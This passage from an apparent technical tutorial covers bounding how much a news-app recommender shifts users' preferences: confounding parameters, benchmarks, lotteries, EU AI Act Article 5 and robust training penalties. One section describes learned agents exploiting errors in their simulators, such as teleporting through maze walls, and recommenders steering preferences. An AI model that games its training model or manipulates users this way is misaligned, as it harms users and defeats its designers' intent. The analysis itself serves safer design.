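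Wrong answers and missing users can also occur together. In the news app, suppose the error rates $f$ and $g$ may each be as high as 10% and may differ between the groups, and that 90% of users answer in one group and 80% in the other. We first correct the shares for wrong answers and then remove the 500 extra respondents. Among people who would answer on either feed, the shift could be anywhere from 6 to 42 points, even though a lottery assigned the feeds.

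## From interval to verdict: how large the parameters may be, and what to report

We can't reach a verdict from an interval for the shift until someone decides how large a shift would matter. Suppose an assessor decides, before looking at the data, that the news app is allowed to raise the share of users who prefer sensational news by at most 10 percentage points. We return to the original logs, with no lottery, and assume that everyone answered the final survey correctly.

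### Three possible verdicts

The shift is too large if the whole interval lies above the threshold, and acceptable if the whole interval lies below it. If the threshold falls inside the interval, the verdict is undetermined. The app's verdict depends on Λ, the largest factor by which a hidden cause may multiply or divide a user's odds of exposure.

| Λ | Shift in points | Threshold of 10 | Threshold of 25 |
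|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | above | below |
| 1.1 | 16 to 24 | above | below |
| 1.2 | 12 to 27 | above | undetermined |
| 1.3 | 8 to 29 | undetermined | undetermined |
| 1.5 | 0 to 33 | undetermined | undetermined |

An assessor can conclude that the shift exceeds 10 points only if Λ is below 1.25. Raising Λ cannot produce the verdict "below 10", because the interval always contains the naive estimate of 20. An assessor who suspects that the true shift is small needs other evidence to show it.

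An "undetermined" verdict is easy to misreport. A company could truthfully write that its analysis found no conclusive evidence of a shift above 10 points, even though at Λ = 1.3 the logs are equally consistent with a shift of 8 points and one of 29. Analysts also have to set the threshold before seeing the interval, since someone who already knows it runs from 8 to 29 could pick 7 or 30 to get the verdict they want.

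### Comparison with recorded factors

The verdict now depends on whether a hidden cause could change someone's odds of exposure by a factor of 1.25. Analysts usually judge this by benchmarking, which means treating a recorded factor as if it were hidden and measuring how strong it would have been. *Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding for survival* (2026) describes a simple way to do this. For each recorded factor, the analyst calculates people's odds of exposure with and without it and takes the largest ratio between the two in either direction.

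Suppose the app recorded who opened it every day before the launch. Daily users were 40% of the total, and 56% of them got the ranking, compared with 46% of the rest. Knowing that someone was a daily user raises their odds of exposure from 1 to 1.27, and knowing that they weren't lowers the odds to 0.85, a factor of 1.17. The benchmark is the larger factor, 1.27. If daily users were no keener on sensational news than others on the same feed, adjusting for daily use leaves the tipping values unchanged. A hidden cause as strongly linked to exposure as daily use could then reduce the shift to just under 10 points, but it could not explain the whole gap, which would take a Λ of 1.5.

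The same paper applied its recipe to data in which right heart catheterisation, a way of monitoring critically ill patients, seemed to lower survival at 30 days. Most of the recorded factors were stronger than the tipping value, and only 8 or 9, depending on the method, were weaker. An unrecorded factor of ordinary strength could have explained the result, so the paper draws no conclusion about harm.

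Byun and colleagues were more confident about their study of who received the COVID-19 drug Paxlovid. They found that, among patients who would have died untreated, Black patients received it less often than White or Asian patients. The finding holds for sensitivity parameters up to 1.11 for the comparison with White patients and 1.21 for the comparison with Asian patients. Their parameter compares chances of treatment, not odds. When they treated diabetes as the hidden factor, they got 1.09 and concluded that only a hidden cause more influential than diabetes could explain the disparities. But 1.09 is close to 1.11, and a single recorded factor is a weak benchmark. Diabetes affects how much a patient needs the drug, but how quickly she can see a doctor may matter more for whether she gets it.

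Benchmarks have sampling error too. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (2026) uses the example of people who lost a sibling and later had less education. The hidden factor might be whether the dead sibling had been disabled, and the benchmark is whether the mother had a teenage birth. The comparison is inconclusive when confidence limits are used, because the largest plausible coefficient for a teenage birth (−0.383) is slightly larger in magnitude than the smallest plausible one for a sibling's death (−0.344). *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* (2025) compares recorded factors with two tipping values, one for the estimate alone and one that allows for sampling error. It also removes several factors at once, which gives some idea of the combined effect of several hidden causes. In the news app, two independent causes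 as strong as daily use could change someone's odds by a factor of about 1.6 if both acted in the same direction.

A more basic objection is that nothing ties hidden causes to recorded ones. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2023) points out that the true strength can differ from the benchmark by any amount, even with unlimited data. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) stresses that benchmarks do not limit the real hidden cause unless the analyst makes the strong assumption that it resembles the recorded factors. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) also warns against using benchmarks to rule out hidden causes.

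The assumption is more believable when software chose the exposure than when users did. If software chose every slate in a feed, the company probably recorded the features that mattered most, and any feature the analyst lacks may well be weaker. When people decide for themselves how long to use a companion chatbot, the company records almost none of their reasons, and the strongest one could easily be missing.

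The recipe can also be too cautious, because it takes the largest ratio for anyone. If 50 employees tested the ranking and all of them kept it, "is an employee" has an infinite benchmark although it hardly affects the average. *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (2022) reports a similar criticism, that a single value of the recorded data can determine the limit in models like Tan's. It proposes limiting how much hidden causes change the chance of exposure on average. An assessor who keeps Λ should at least separate out groups like these employees before benchmarking.

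### Effects whose size is already known

Benchmarking relies on resemblance, but an analyst who knows the true size of some effect can set a firm minimum for Λ. The interval for that effect has to contain the true size, so any Λ whose interval excludes it is too small.

The simplest case is an outcome that the system could not have affected. Suppose 55% of users on the ranking, and 45% of the others, grew up in a household that took a tabloid newspaper. The ranking can't have changed anyone's childhood, so its true effect on this outcome is zero. The interval must therefore include zero, which requires Λ to be at least 55 ÷ 45 = 1.22. This minimum carries over to the main question if whatever drew people from tabloid households to the ranking also affects their taste in news today. That seems likely here, but would be much less likely if the outcome were, say, the user's blood group.

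Preferences from before the launch can be used the same way. If 52% of the people who later got the ranking already preferred sensational news, compared with 48% of the others, Λ must be at least 1.08. The assessor should then adjust for initial preferences, but the two groups may still have been changing at different speeds. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) offers a benchmark for this, which assumes that hidden causes after exposure are no stronger than those revealed in earlier periods. The paper measures their strength by how much variation they explain, but the same idea can be shown in percentage points. Suppose the gap between the groups was 1 point a month before the launch, 4 points at the launch and 20 points a month later. It grew by 3 points in the month before the launch and by 16 in the month after. If hidden causes widened or narrowed the gap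 by at most 3 points in that second month, the ranking raised the share of exposed users who prefer sensational news by between 13 and 19 points. A scandal in that month that interested only the kind of person who got the ranking would break the assumption.

A small lottery is better because it measures the preference in question. Suppose the company assigns feeds by lottery to 1,000 more users, and 54% of those on the ranked feed end up preferring sensational news, compared with 46% of those on the random feed. The estimated shift is 8 points, which is consistent with the logs only if Λ is at least 1.3.

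The lottery result has a wide margin of error, however, and De Bartolomeis and colleagues show how to allow for it. They start at Λ = 1 (which they write as Γ) and test whether the lottery estimate falls outside the interval from the logs by more than sampling error could explain. They raise Λ in small steps until the test no longer rejects. The value at which they stop is a 95% lower confidence limit on the true strength of the hidden causes. They flag the study if this limit is higher than the tipping value. In the news app the limit is about 1.14, below the tipping value of 1.25, so the app's claim passes this test, although the lottery's best estimate contradicts it.

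One test of the method used data from the Women's Health Initiative, which studied hormone replacement therapy in both a trial and an observational study. The observational data suggested that the therapy protected women against heart disease and stroke, but the trial suggested the opposite. Researchers later traced much of the conflict to a hidden cause, the time since a woman had started the therapy.

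| Outcome | Women in the observational data | Tipping value | Lower limit on hidden causes | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | No previous use | 1.017 | 1.052 | yes |
| Stroke | Up to 20 years' use | 1.172 | 1.207 | yes |
| Heart disease | No previous use | 1.017 | 1.009 | no |
| Heart disease | Up to 20 years' use | 1.164 | 1.224 | yes |

A test for any hidden cause would have flagged all four analyses, including the third, where the hidden cause was too weak to matter. The two stroke results are consistent with some experts' view that other hidden causes remain even after accounting for time since starting.

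An assessor can use this limit to reject a claimed Λ but not to justify one. In simulations, the limit fell well short of the true strength when the hidden cause had little to do with the outcome. It also misses biases that cancel out on average. The limit is valid only if people with the same recorded data respond the same way in the lottery and in the logs. That is doubtful when a platform recruits volunteers for its lottery, as in the Facebook study of 2020, because a difference between volunteers and other users would look like a hidden cause.

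De Bartolomeis and colleagues argue for using a lottery to check the logs even though the lottery already estimates the shift directly. The logs are larger, so they can provide information about small subgroups for which the lottery has too few people.

### One limit for everybody, or one for each user and item

Recommender researchers have also had to choose a limit. In 2022 Ding, Wu and colleagues introduced the Robust Deconfounder in *Addressing Unmeasured Confounder for Recommendation with Sensitivity Analysis*. It applies a single limit to every pair of user and item. Their data sets include some feedback on items that the platform showed at random, and they tune the limit and their other settings on 5% of it. On music ratings from Yahoo, one version of the method raised a standard ranking score from 0.654 to 0.679. They leave estimating the limit from data to future work.

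The parameter value that gives the best rankings may not match the real strength of the hidden causes. A recommender can rank badly if it allows for hidden causes that are too strong, so tuning may favour a small value. The tuned value also concerns how people respond to an item, not whether their preferences change afterwards, so an assessor shouldn't use it to bound a shift.

*PUID* replaces the single limit with one for each user and item, calculated from the logs. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when an outcome is certain. Let $o$ record whether the user saw the item, and let $x_u$ and $x_i$ be the recorded features of the user and the item. With two weights $a$ and $b$, the limit is

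$$\Gamma_{u,i} = a\,[H(o) - H(o \mid x_u)] + b\,[H(o \mid x_u) - H(o \mid x_u, x_i)]$$

Each bracket is the amount of uncertainty that recorded features remove. The paper assumes that a user's hidden features matter in proportion to her recorded ones, which is the same kind of assumption as in benchmarking. But the formula gives a higher limit when recorded features explain more, whereas much of the paper's argument is that hidden causes matter more when recorded features explain little. The limit must also be at least 1 to make sense, but the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome never exceeds 0.69 in natural logarithms, so the result depends on how large the analyst makes $a$ and $b$. Like the Robust Deconfounder, the method is designed for accurate recommendations.

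Varying the limit across users is still a good idea for an audit, provided the assessor can defend each value. Suppose half of the news app's users have long records and half are new, with the same shares preferring sensational news in both halves. With Λ = 1.1 for users with long records and 1.5 for new users, the shift is between 8 and 28 points, compared with between 0 and 33 if Λ is 1.5 for everybody.

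### When users ignore the lottery

A large lottery removes the need for Λ, but only if people use the feed they are assigned. Suppose that 20% of the users assigned to the ranking switch back to the random feed, and that nobody assigned to the random feed can get the ranking. Among users assigned to the ranking, 67.5% of those who keep it and 30% of those who switch back prefer sensational news, which makes 60% overall. Among users assigned to the random feed, 40% do.

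Comparing the groups as the lottery formed them gives a shift of 20 points, which is a fair estimate of the effect of assigning the ranking, though not of using it. Dropping the people who switched back and comparing 67.5% with 40% gives 27.5 points, but this comparison is biased because those people were less keen on sensational news to begin with, and similar people are still in the other group.

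We can bound the effect of using the ranking even though we don't know what the 20% who switched back would have preferred after a month on it. Users who kept the ranking and prefer sensational news make up 54% of the group assigned to it, so if everyone had used it, the share preferring sensational news would be between 54% and 74%. If nobody had used it, the share would be 40%. The shift is therefore between 14 and 34 points, which is above the threshold of 10 without any assumption about why people switched. The bounds do assume that the assignment affects preferences only through the feed people use. This would be false if annoyance at losing a familiar feed changed people's preferences.

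Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl published sharp bounds for such trials in 1997. They sort people into 16 types, according to which feed a person would use under each assignment and what she would prefer on each feed. A linear program then finds the mixtures of types that fit the data and give the smallest and largest possible shift. The width of the bounds is at most the share of people in one group who don't use their assigned feed plus the same share in the other group, which is 20 points here. The bounds can be narrower than those from Manski's reasoning about a staggered launch, but only if the data show that some people do the opposite of whatever the lottery assigns.

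The whole 20-point difference must come from the 80% who use the ranking when they get it, so their average shift is 20 ÷ 0.8 = 25 points. This may be the more useful figure if the company plans to let people opt out.

### Adding sampling error to an interval

With 5,000 users in each group, the sampling interval for the naive estimate is only about 4 points wide, while the range at Λ = 1.5 is 33 points wide. A company that publishes only the sampling interval therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty.

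A complete report has to allow for both. The resampling method of Zhao and colleagues, called the percentile bootstrap, gives an interval that contains the entire range with 95% confidence. Guido Imbens and Charles Manski proposed a less demanding target in 2004, an interval that contains the true shift with 95% confidence. The true shift can't be close to both ends of a wide range at once, so only one end can cause a miss. They move each end outwards by $c$ standard errors, where

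$$\Phi\left(c + \frac{\text{width of the range}}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi(-c) = 0.95$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\sigma$ is the larger of the two standard errors. The value of $c$ is 1.96 when the range has no width and falls to 1.645 when the range is many standard errors wide.

In the news app with Λ = 1.2, the range is 12 to 27 points, with standard errors of 1.1 points at the lower end and 0.9 at the upper. The interval is 10.2 to 28.1 with $c$ = 1.645 and 9.9 to 28.4 with $c$ = 1.96. Only the first lies entirely above the 10-point threshold, so an assessor should choose a method before seeing the result. The tipping value for the 10-point claim falls from 1.25 to about 1.2 with either method.

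Both methods need care where the formula for a bound switches between expressions, as it does in the app at Λ = 1.5. Byun and colleagues' bounds switch in the same way for different patients. To calculate standard errors in the usual way, they had to assume that few patients lie close to the switching point.

### A model report

The table shows what an assessor could publish about the news app, including the lottery among 1,000 further users.

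| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The new ranking raised the share of users who prefer sensational news by more than 10 points in a month |
| Baseline | A random feed in the same month |
| Exposure | 5,000 users on each feed, with no lottery |
| Preference measure | One survey question, assuming correct answers from everyone |
| Naive estimate | 20 points (18 to 22 with sampling error) |
| Hidden causes of any strength | −40 to 60 points |
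| Tipping value, more than 10 points | 1.25 (1.2 with sampling error) |
| Tipping value, any rise | 1.5 (1.44 with sampling error) |
| Evidence about Λ | Strongest recorded factor 1.27; childhood newspapers at least 1.22; lottery 1.3, or at least 1.14 with sampling error |
| Interval at Λ = 1.3 | 8 to 29 points (6 to 31 with sampling error) |
| Lottery alone | 8 points (2 to 14 with sampling error) |
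| Verdict | Some rise; undetermined whether it exceeds 10 points |
| What could settle it | A lottery with about 5,000 users on each feed |

The intervals from the logs and the lottery overlap between 6 and 14 points, but the assessor shouldn't report the overlap as a third interval, because the lottery also helped to set Λ and the two intervals therefore aren't independent. The last row assumes that the estimate from a larger lottery would stay near 8 points, which would put the upper limit of its interval just below 10.

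If some survey answers were missing, the report would need a line with the trimming bounds from earlier, and if some were wrong, a line with the error rates. Readers can then see which assumption adds most to the width of the interval. If errors in survey answers widen it more than Λ does, paying for a better survey would help more than further argument about hidden causes.

### A product release reported in this form

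Microsoft has published a data set that shows how such a report can fail. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) studies a Windows feature, which the company did not identify, using data from two weeks of December 2022. In one group of devices, a lottery decided which ones had the feature during those two weeks. In a similar group, users had been able to switch it on themselves for some months, and 4.5% had done so. The outcomes measure device performance rather than preferences, so the study is only a test of the method.

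The feature mainly targeted a yes-or-no outcome that occurred on nearly all devices without it. The lottery showed that the feature reduced the chance of this outcome by 43 percentage points. The best estimate from the users who opted in was a reduction of 54 points, after adjusting for many recorded factors.

Suppose we had only the second group and wanted to know whether the reduction exceeded 50 points. Young and Dillon benchmarked a hidden cause against total device use, the strongest recorded factor for a different outcome. A hidden cause that strong would have moved the estimate by only about a point, and one twice as strong would have left it above 50, so we would have wrongly reported that the reduction exceeded 50 points.

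A rough calculation with the single-exposure formula gives a very different impression. The claim that the reduction exceeds 50 points is no longer supported once Λ reaches about 1.1. At Λ = 1.3, the reduction is between 42 and 64 points, a range that includes the true value. A modest hidden cause could therefore account for the error if it was closely related to the outcome. The benchmark didn't reveal this because the recorded factors predicted the target outcome barely better than random guessing, so they were a poor guide to the strength of a cause that was closely related to it.

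The claim that the feature reduced the outcome at all was safe, because a hidden cause would have had to explain about 75% of the remaining variation in both exposure and outcome to remove the effect. Young and Dillon recommend checking how well the recorded factors predict the outcome, and testing thresholds other than zero when the size of an effect matters.

The feature also slightly raised a second, more general measure of performance. A hidden cause that explained 1.31% of the remaining variation in both this measure and exposure to the feature could have removed the estimated effect, and total device use was about that strong. A cautious assessor would have said "undetermined", yet the estimate from the logs matched the one from the lottery. The tipping value reflects how large an effect is compared with the unexplained variation, not whether a hidden cause is present.

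A verdict of "below" is rarer. Kalra's experiment on the Indian video platform comes close to one for political attitudes, since her survey could rule out a 5-point difference from the random feed after a month. With a threshold of 5 points, the verdict would be "below" for those attitudes and that month, but it wouldn't apply to tastes the survey didn't cover.

### Who bears the burden when the verdict is undetermined

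When the verdict is undetermined, what happens to the ranking depends on who has the burden of proof. If the people who allege harm must prove it, the ranking stays in place. That rewards a company for keeping poor records and running no lottery, since both widen the interval. If the company must prove that the shift is small, it has to stop using the ranking. In the news app, the company couldn't prove from its logs that the shift is below 10 points, even with Λ = 1. If this rule applied to every product change, it would also stop many harmless ones.

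The company should probably have to settle the matter, because only it can assign feeds. If it has already launched the ranking, it can't reasonably object that a lottery would expose people to a suspected harm, because taking the ranking away from a random group exposes nobody new. De Bartolomeis and colleagues suggest a similar routine for monitoring newly approved drugs, in which researchers look for the missing factors if they find signs of strong hidden causes, and continue the analysis if they find signs of only weak ones. A regulator could let a company keep its ranking for a fixed period while it runs the lottery, and treat a failure to run one as a reason to withdraw the ranking. The period should be shorter when the possible shift is large or hard to reverse.

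### The legal standard in the EU

The legal test is narrower than whether preferences shifted. Article 5 of the EU AI Act (*Chapter II*) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", and do so in a way that "causes or is reasonably likely to cause" significant harm.

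The article refers to decisions people would not otherwise have taken, which requires a comparison with a baseline, but it doesn't specify which one. It concerns behaviour and decisions, so a shift in taste would matter mainly if it led people to do something, such as buy a subscription. It also gives no figure for "appreciably", so a threshold of 10 points would be the assessor's own choice, and a court might not accept it.

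The words "reasonably likely" apply to the harm, while the distortion has to be either the system's objective or its effect. If nobody can show that the company intended the distortion, an undetermined verdict about the effect leaves that condition unproven, however serious the harm would be. Repeated exposure counts because the Act's preamble, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 29* page, includes harms that accumulate over time. An assessor should therefore bound the effect of months of use, where the intervals are widest.

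The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on these bans are non-binding, according to Pingen (2025), *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the guidelines require every condition of a ban to be met. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* adds that the distortion must go beyond "lawful persuasion". A verdict that the ranking shifted preferences by more than 10 points would support only part of a case. Someone would still have to show that the ranking used a forbidden technique, that it impaired informed decisions, and that significant harm followed or was reasonably likely to.

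## Penalties that hold when the dynamics model is wrong

An assessor usually judges a finished recommender. A company can use the same estimates of preference shift during training, by penalizing the recommender for the shift it causes. The penalty comes from a learned dynamics model, so an error in the model affects which recommender the company ends up with, as well as what the company believes about that recommender.

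### Charging a recommender for the shifts it causes

Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders to maximise engagement minus a charge for each of two baselines:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^T u_t^{\pi}\right] - \nu_1 D(u^{\pi}, u_0) - \nu_2 D(u^{\pi}, u^{\text{rnd}})$$

The first term is engagement, the value of the items a user picks, judged by her preferences at the time. The other terms charge for the distance from her initial preferences $u_0$ and from $u^{\text{rnd}}$, the preferences she would have had on a random feed. Since $D$ is the difference between two valuations of the same items, the whole objective is a weighted sum of three valuations:

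$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)\,x_t^T u_t^{\pi} + \nu_1\, x_t^T u_0 + \nu_2\, x_t^T u_t^{\text{rnd}}\right]$$

Carroll and colleagues gave the three valuations equal weight, setting $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ to one third each. They describe this as hedging their bets about how heavily to penalize a shift, while making explicit that the penalty shouldn't be zero. The second formula also shows that $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ shouldn't add up to more than 1, because the weight on current preferences would then be negative and the recommender would gain by showing people things they dislike. Implementations should follow these formulas, because the paper's pseudocode adds $D$ to the reward instead of subtracting it.

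The table shows how the recommenders did with the simulated users' true preferences. The last column adds up the three valuations.

| Recommender | Trained on | Engagement | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next click only, no charge | true users | 5.71 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no charge | true users | 7.49 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, no charge | learned model | 6.40 | 3.36 |
| Next click only, with charge | true users | 6.20 | 12.90 |
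| Long-term, with charge | true users | 5.28 | 16.05 |
| Long-term, with charge | learned model | 5.48 | 15.52 |

With true users, the penalty raised the sum for the long-term recommender from 6.33 to 16.05 and cut engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it is about 30%, and a company that depends on engagement might disagree. The penalised recommenders were trained to maximise the sum, so its rise shows that the training worked, but not that equal weights are the right measure of what is good for users.

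The last row is the most encouraging for a company that can't experiment on the public. Training against the learned model lowered the penalized recommender's score by only about half a point. The learned model's estimate of that score was also fairly accurate, at 15.15, but its estimate for the unpenalized recommender was 7.17, more than twice the true score of 3.36. Perhaps the penalty kept users close to the states that the logs covered, where the model was reliable, but the experiment doesn't test this.

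### Why training finds the simulator's mistakes

A recommender trained in a simulator is rewarded for the simulator's mistakes as much as for real effects, so mistakes that are small on average can do a lot of damage. Suppose a company has 100 kinds of slate, and each would switch 10% of the users who see it to a new preference. The model's estimates of these rates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the slates are otherwise equally engaging, a recommender penalized for shifts will settle on the slate with the lowest estimated rate. The lowest of 100 such estimates is typically about 2.5 standard deviations below the average, so this slate will seem to switch about 5% of users. It will actually switch 10%, twice what the company expected, even though the model's errors average out to roughly zero.

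Model exploitation occurs when an agent learns to take advantage of errors in its dynamics model. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, give the example of an agent that learns to teleport through the walls of a simulated maze. They note that exploitation is concentrated where the training data are thin. A recommender that shifts preferences leads people into such regions.

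*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the problem in terms of rankings. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true value of a policy and $\hat{J}(\pi)$ its value according to the learned model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat{J}(\pi') > \hat{J}(\pi)$$

The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. If a small change to a policy, such as showing one kind of slate a little more often, raises its value in the model but lowers its value in reality, the policies before and after the change are a reversed pair. The model avoids reversals only if the two values rise and fall together everywhere, in which case it ranks all policies correctly, or if one of the two values is the same for every policy. A short list of policies may happen to contain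 no reversed pair, but this isn't guaranteed.

In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the learned user model ranks two recommenders in the wrong order, both with and without a penalty. One recommender was trained on the true users and the other on the learned model. Without the penalty, the first gets more engagement from the true users, 7.49 against 6.40, but the learned model estimates 5.58 and 6.49. With the penalty, the true sums are 16.05 and 15.52, but the model's estimates are 14.87 and 15.15. We should expect this, because training searches for the best policy for the users it is given. The ranking therefore reverses whenever the best policy for the learned users differs from the best one for the true users.

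A reversal can be harmless if the two policies are nearly equally good, as the charged recommenders are. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore also defines a relaxed version of exploitation and derives a safe horizon, a planning period within which the relaxed version is guaranteed not to occur. This period could be too short to include a slow shift in preferences.

Simulated conversations have the same weakness. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) examines a common type of simulator that generates a user's replies from a fixed description of the whole conversation. It finds that when conversations differ from those in the training data, the variance of the simulator's errors grows geometrically with each turn. The paper's variance ratio reached 4.89 after five turns for this type, but only 1.26 for a simulator that updated the user's state at every turn, even after the researchers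 had corrupted 30% of its training labels. A company that trains a chatbot against simulated users should prefer the second type, but the chatbot could still exploit its errors, which build up more slowly.

### Charging for the worst plausible shift

One response is to stop trusting a single model. The company instead specifies an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, which contains all the dynamics models it isn't willing to rule out. It then looks for the policy that does best when the worst model in the set is the true one:

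$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}}\ \left\{ \mathbb{E}_P[\text{engagement under } \pi] - \lambda\, D_P(\pi) \right\}$$

Here $D_P(\pi)$ is the shift that policy $\pi$ would cause if the dynamics were $P$. The weight λ is the engagement the company would give up to avoid one unit of shift. It is unrelated to the sensitivity parameter Λ, which determines the size of the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$. The last term is a robust penalty, which means it penalizes the preference shift computed under the worst model in $\mathcal{U}$.

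Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published ways to compute robust policies in 2005. According to the survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), such a policy is meant to perform well even when the environment differs from the one it was trained for. Recommender researchers have also planned for worst cases, mostly to protect the quality of recommendations. *Distributionally robust optimization for recommendation selection* (2026) uses this approach to choose a fixed number of items for each user. On three public sets of ratings, its selections were more diverse than those of existing methods and equally accurate. No published study appears to have applied a robust penalty to preference shift, so the procedure below is a new use of robust control.

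Suppose for simplicity that the charge depends only on where users end up. The company works backwards from the last step. Let $V_0(x)$ be −λ if a user in state $x$ has switched to the new preference and 0 if she hasn't. For $k$ steps before the end,

$$V_k(x) = \max_{a}\ \min_{P}\ \left[\, r(x,a) + \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x, a)\, V_{k-1}(x') \right]$$

where $r(x,a)$ is the engagement from showing slate $a$ to a user in state $x$. Mathematicians call this calculation a robust Bellman backup. For each state and slate, the company finds the transition probabilities that give the lowest value. With the limit that Bennett and colleagues place on each probability, this needs only the average and the worst tail of the next state's values. Next comes the policy step, in which the company picks the slate whose lowest value is highest. It then moves back one step and repeats the process. Bennett and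 colleagues evaluate a policy that is already fixed, so the policy step is an addition to their method.

A real app has too many states to list in a table. The company can instead use regression to estimate the worst-case values of its current policy, adjust the policy to score higher on those estimates, and repeat.

Working state by state again requires a rectangular uncertainty set. Bruns-Smith treats all the actions in a state together and relies on a 2013 result by Wolfram Wiesemann and colleagues that such problems can still be solved efficiently. He warns that the minimum may come from a different model at each step, even though the world follows only one. In one of his test problems, this made the bound 0.002 to 0.03 too low over 28 steps, and less than 0.0003 too low over 508. The two policies he was comparing differed in value by about 0.14 in the standard version of that problem,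 so the looseness could matter in short runs.

### Ten steps with a worst-case switching rate

The lasting-switch example shows how the robust penalty changes a decision. At each of ten steps, the company can either push (show the new ranking) or leave the user on the random feed. According to the logs, each push has a 10% chance of permanently switching the user to preferring sensational news. The natural drift on the random feed, known from a lottery, is 2% per step. $D$ is now the share of users who have switched by the end, minus the share who would have switched on the random feed alone.

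The company is choosing among three schedules. Pushing at every step produces 10 units of engagement, pushing only at the two most rewarding steps produces 8.5, and never pushing produces 7. With λ = 4, the penalty for a shift of 10 percentage points is 0.4 units.

If the rate after a push may be up to Λ times the logged one, the worst rate at Λ = 1.5 is 15%. A user who hasn't switched and faces one more push has an expected charge of 0.15 × 4 = 0.60. If she faces two, the charge is 0.60 + 0.85 × 0.60 = 1.11, because she has an 85% chance of not switching after the first. Working back to the start in this way gives 3.21 for ten pushes. The random feed alone would account for 0.73 of this, so the robust penalty is 2.48 and the schedule scores 7.52.

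| Λ | Worst chance of a switch per push | Push always | Push twice | Never push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | **8.13** | 7.99 | 7.00 |
| 1.5 | 15% | 7.52 | **7.69** | 7.00 |
| 2.5 | 25% | 6.96 | **7.15** | 7.00 |
| 3.5 | 35% | 6.79 | 6.67 | **7.00** |

A company that trusts its logs pushes at every step. It should push only twice if Λ is between about 1.17 and 2.79, and never if Λ is higher. These two thresholds are tipping values for a decision, and the company can compare them with the evidence about Λ, as an assessor does for a verdict.

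The example fixes each schedule in advance. A recommender that could detect who had already switched would keep pushing those users, including the ones who switched naturally, because a person who has switched permanently can't add to the penalty. A company that doesn't want its most affected users to get the most intense feed would need a measure that also penalizes pushes made after the switch.

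### Two feeds and one unknown model

The lottery also removed a difficulty specific to $D$. An ordinary robust objective needs a worst case for one feed, but $D$ compares two feeds governed by the same unknown model. The simplest bound on $D$ takes the highest possible share of switched users on the company's feed and subtracts the lowest possible share on the random feed. If the true model is in the uncertainty set, the schedule's true score can't be lower than the score computed this way. But the two extremes may come from models that contradict each other.

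If there was no lottery, the estimate of natural drift may also be wrong by up to a factor of 1.5, which puts the true drift between 1.3% and 3%.

| Λ = 1.5 | Push always | Push twice | Never push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst cases taken separately | **7.29** | 7.27 | 6.45 |
| One model for both feeds | 7.29 | **7.60** | 7.00 |
| Drift known to be 2% | 7.52 | **7.69** | 7.00 |

The top right-hand figure should be zero, because never pushing is the random feed and so has no shift relative to it, whatever the dynamics are. The separate calculation gives 0.55 because it uses a drift of 3% when the random feed is the company's choice and 1.3% when it is the baseline. The same mistake affects pushing twice at the eight steps without a push. It doesn't affect always pushing, whose feed never uses the drift rate, and that schedule ranks narrowly first. So calculating cautiously for each schedule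 can still lead to choosing the one that pushes hardest.

With only two unknown rates, the company can find the worst shared model by trying all the combinations, but this doesn't work for a learned model with thousands of states. The state-by-state method no longer gives the exact answer either, because each transition probability affects both feeds, and making it worse for one can make it better for the other. The company could draw many models from the uncertainty set, simulate both feeds in each, and keep the lowest score. This holds both feeds to the same assumptions, but the sample may miss the worst model, which would make the penalty too small. Randomly assigning a small group to the baseline feed is better, because the baseline then doesn't depend on the model.

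### Does caution end in inaction?

A natural objection to worst-case rules is that a cautious enough company would do nothing. In the example, this happens once Λ exceeds 2.79. Carroll, Foote and colleagues reached a similar result when they compared objectives for AI systems that can influence people's preferences. One of their objectives maximises the scores people give at each moment, but only among policies under which preferences develop exactly as they would have without the system. Under this objective, doing nothing was the only optimal policy in most of their examples.

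Their result doesn't show that robustness causes the problem, though, because they assumed that the dynamics were known perfectly. The problem comes from forbidding all influence, even when it is slight or welcome. A penalty with a finite weight allows some influence. At Λ = 1, constant pushing is the best choice in the example, and the penalized recommender in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues still earned 5.28 units of engagement. Allowing for model error raises the penalty only by a limited amount. In the example, 18% of users would have switched anyway, so the excess can't be more than 82 percentage points and the penalty can't exceed 3.27. Constant pushing earns 3 units more than never pushing. If it earned 3.5 more, no value of Λ would lead the company to do nothing.

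The objection is stronger if we consider what the company could lose by being cautious. Suppose it adopts Λ = 3.5 and never pushes. If the logs were right, it scores 7.00 when it could have scored 8.13, a loss of 1.13. If it had trusted the logs and the true rate was 35%, it would have scored 6.79 instead of 7.00, a loss of 0.21. A large Λ therefore protects the company from a small loss but exposes it to a possible large one. Whether that is sensible depends on λ, which is supposed to express how bad the shift is. If the company would regret the shift far more than these figures suggest, λ is too low, and increasing Λ is a poor way to correct it.

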